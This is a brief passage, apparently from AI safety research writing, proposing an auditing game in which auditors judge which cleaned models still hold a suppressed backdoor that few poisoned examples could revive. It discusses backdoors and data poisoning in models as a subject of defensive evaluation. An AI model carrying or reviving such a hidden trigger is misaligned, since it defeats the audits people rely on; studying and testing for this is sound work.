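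An auditing game could test how well auditors identify which cleaned models have a backdoor that could be revived. The organisers would prepare some models in which cleaning had only suppressed a backdoor, some in which it had removed one, and some that had received the same clean training but never had a backdoor. Auditors would receive each model and its starting checkpoint, but not the trigger. The organisers could check the auditors' answers by retraining each model on a few poisoned examples.
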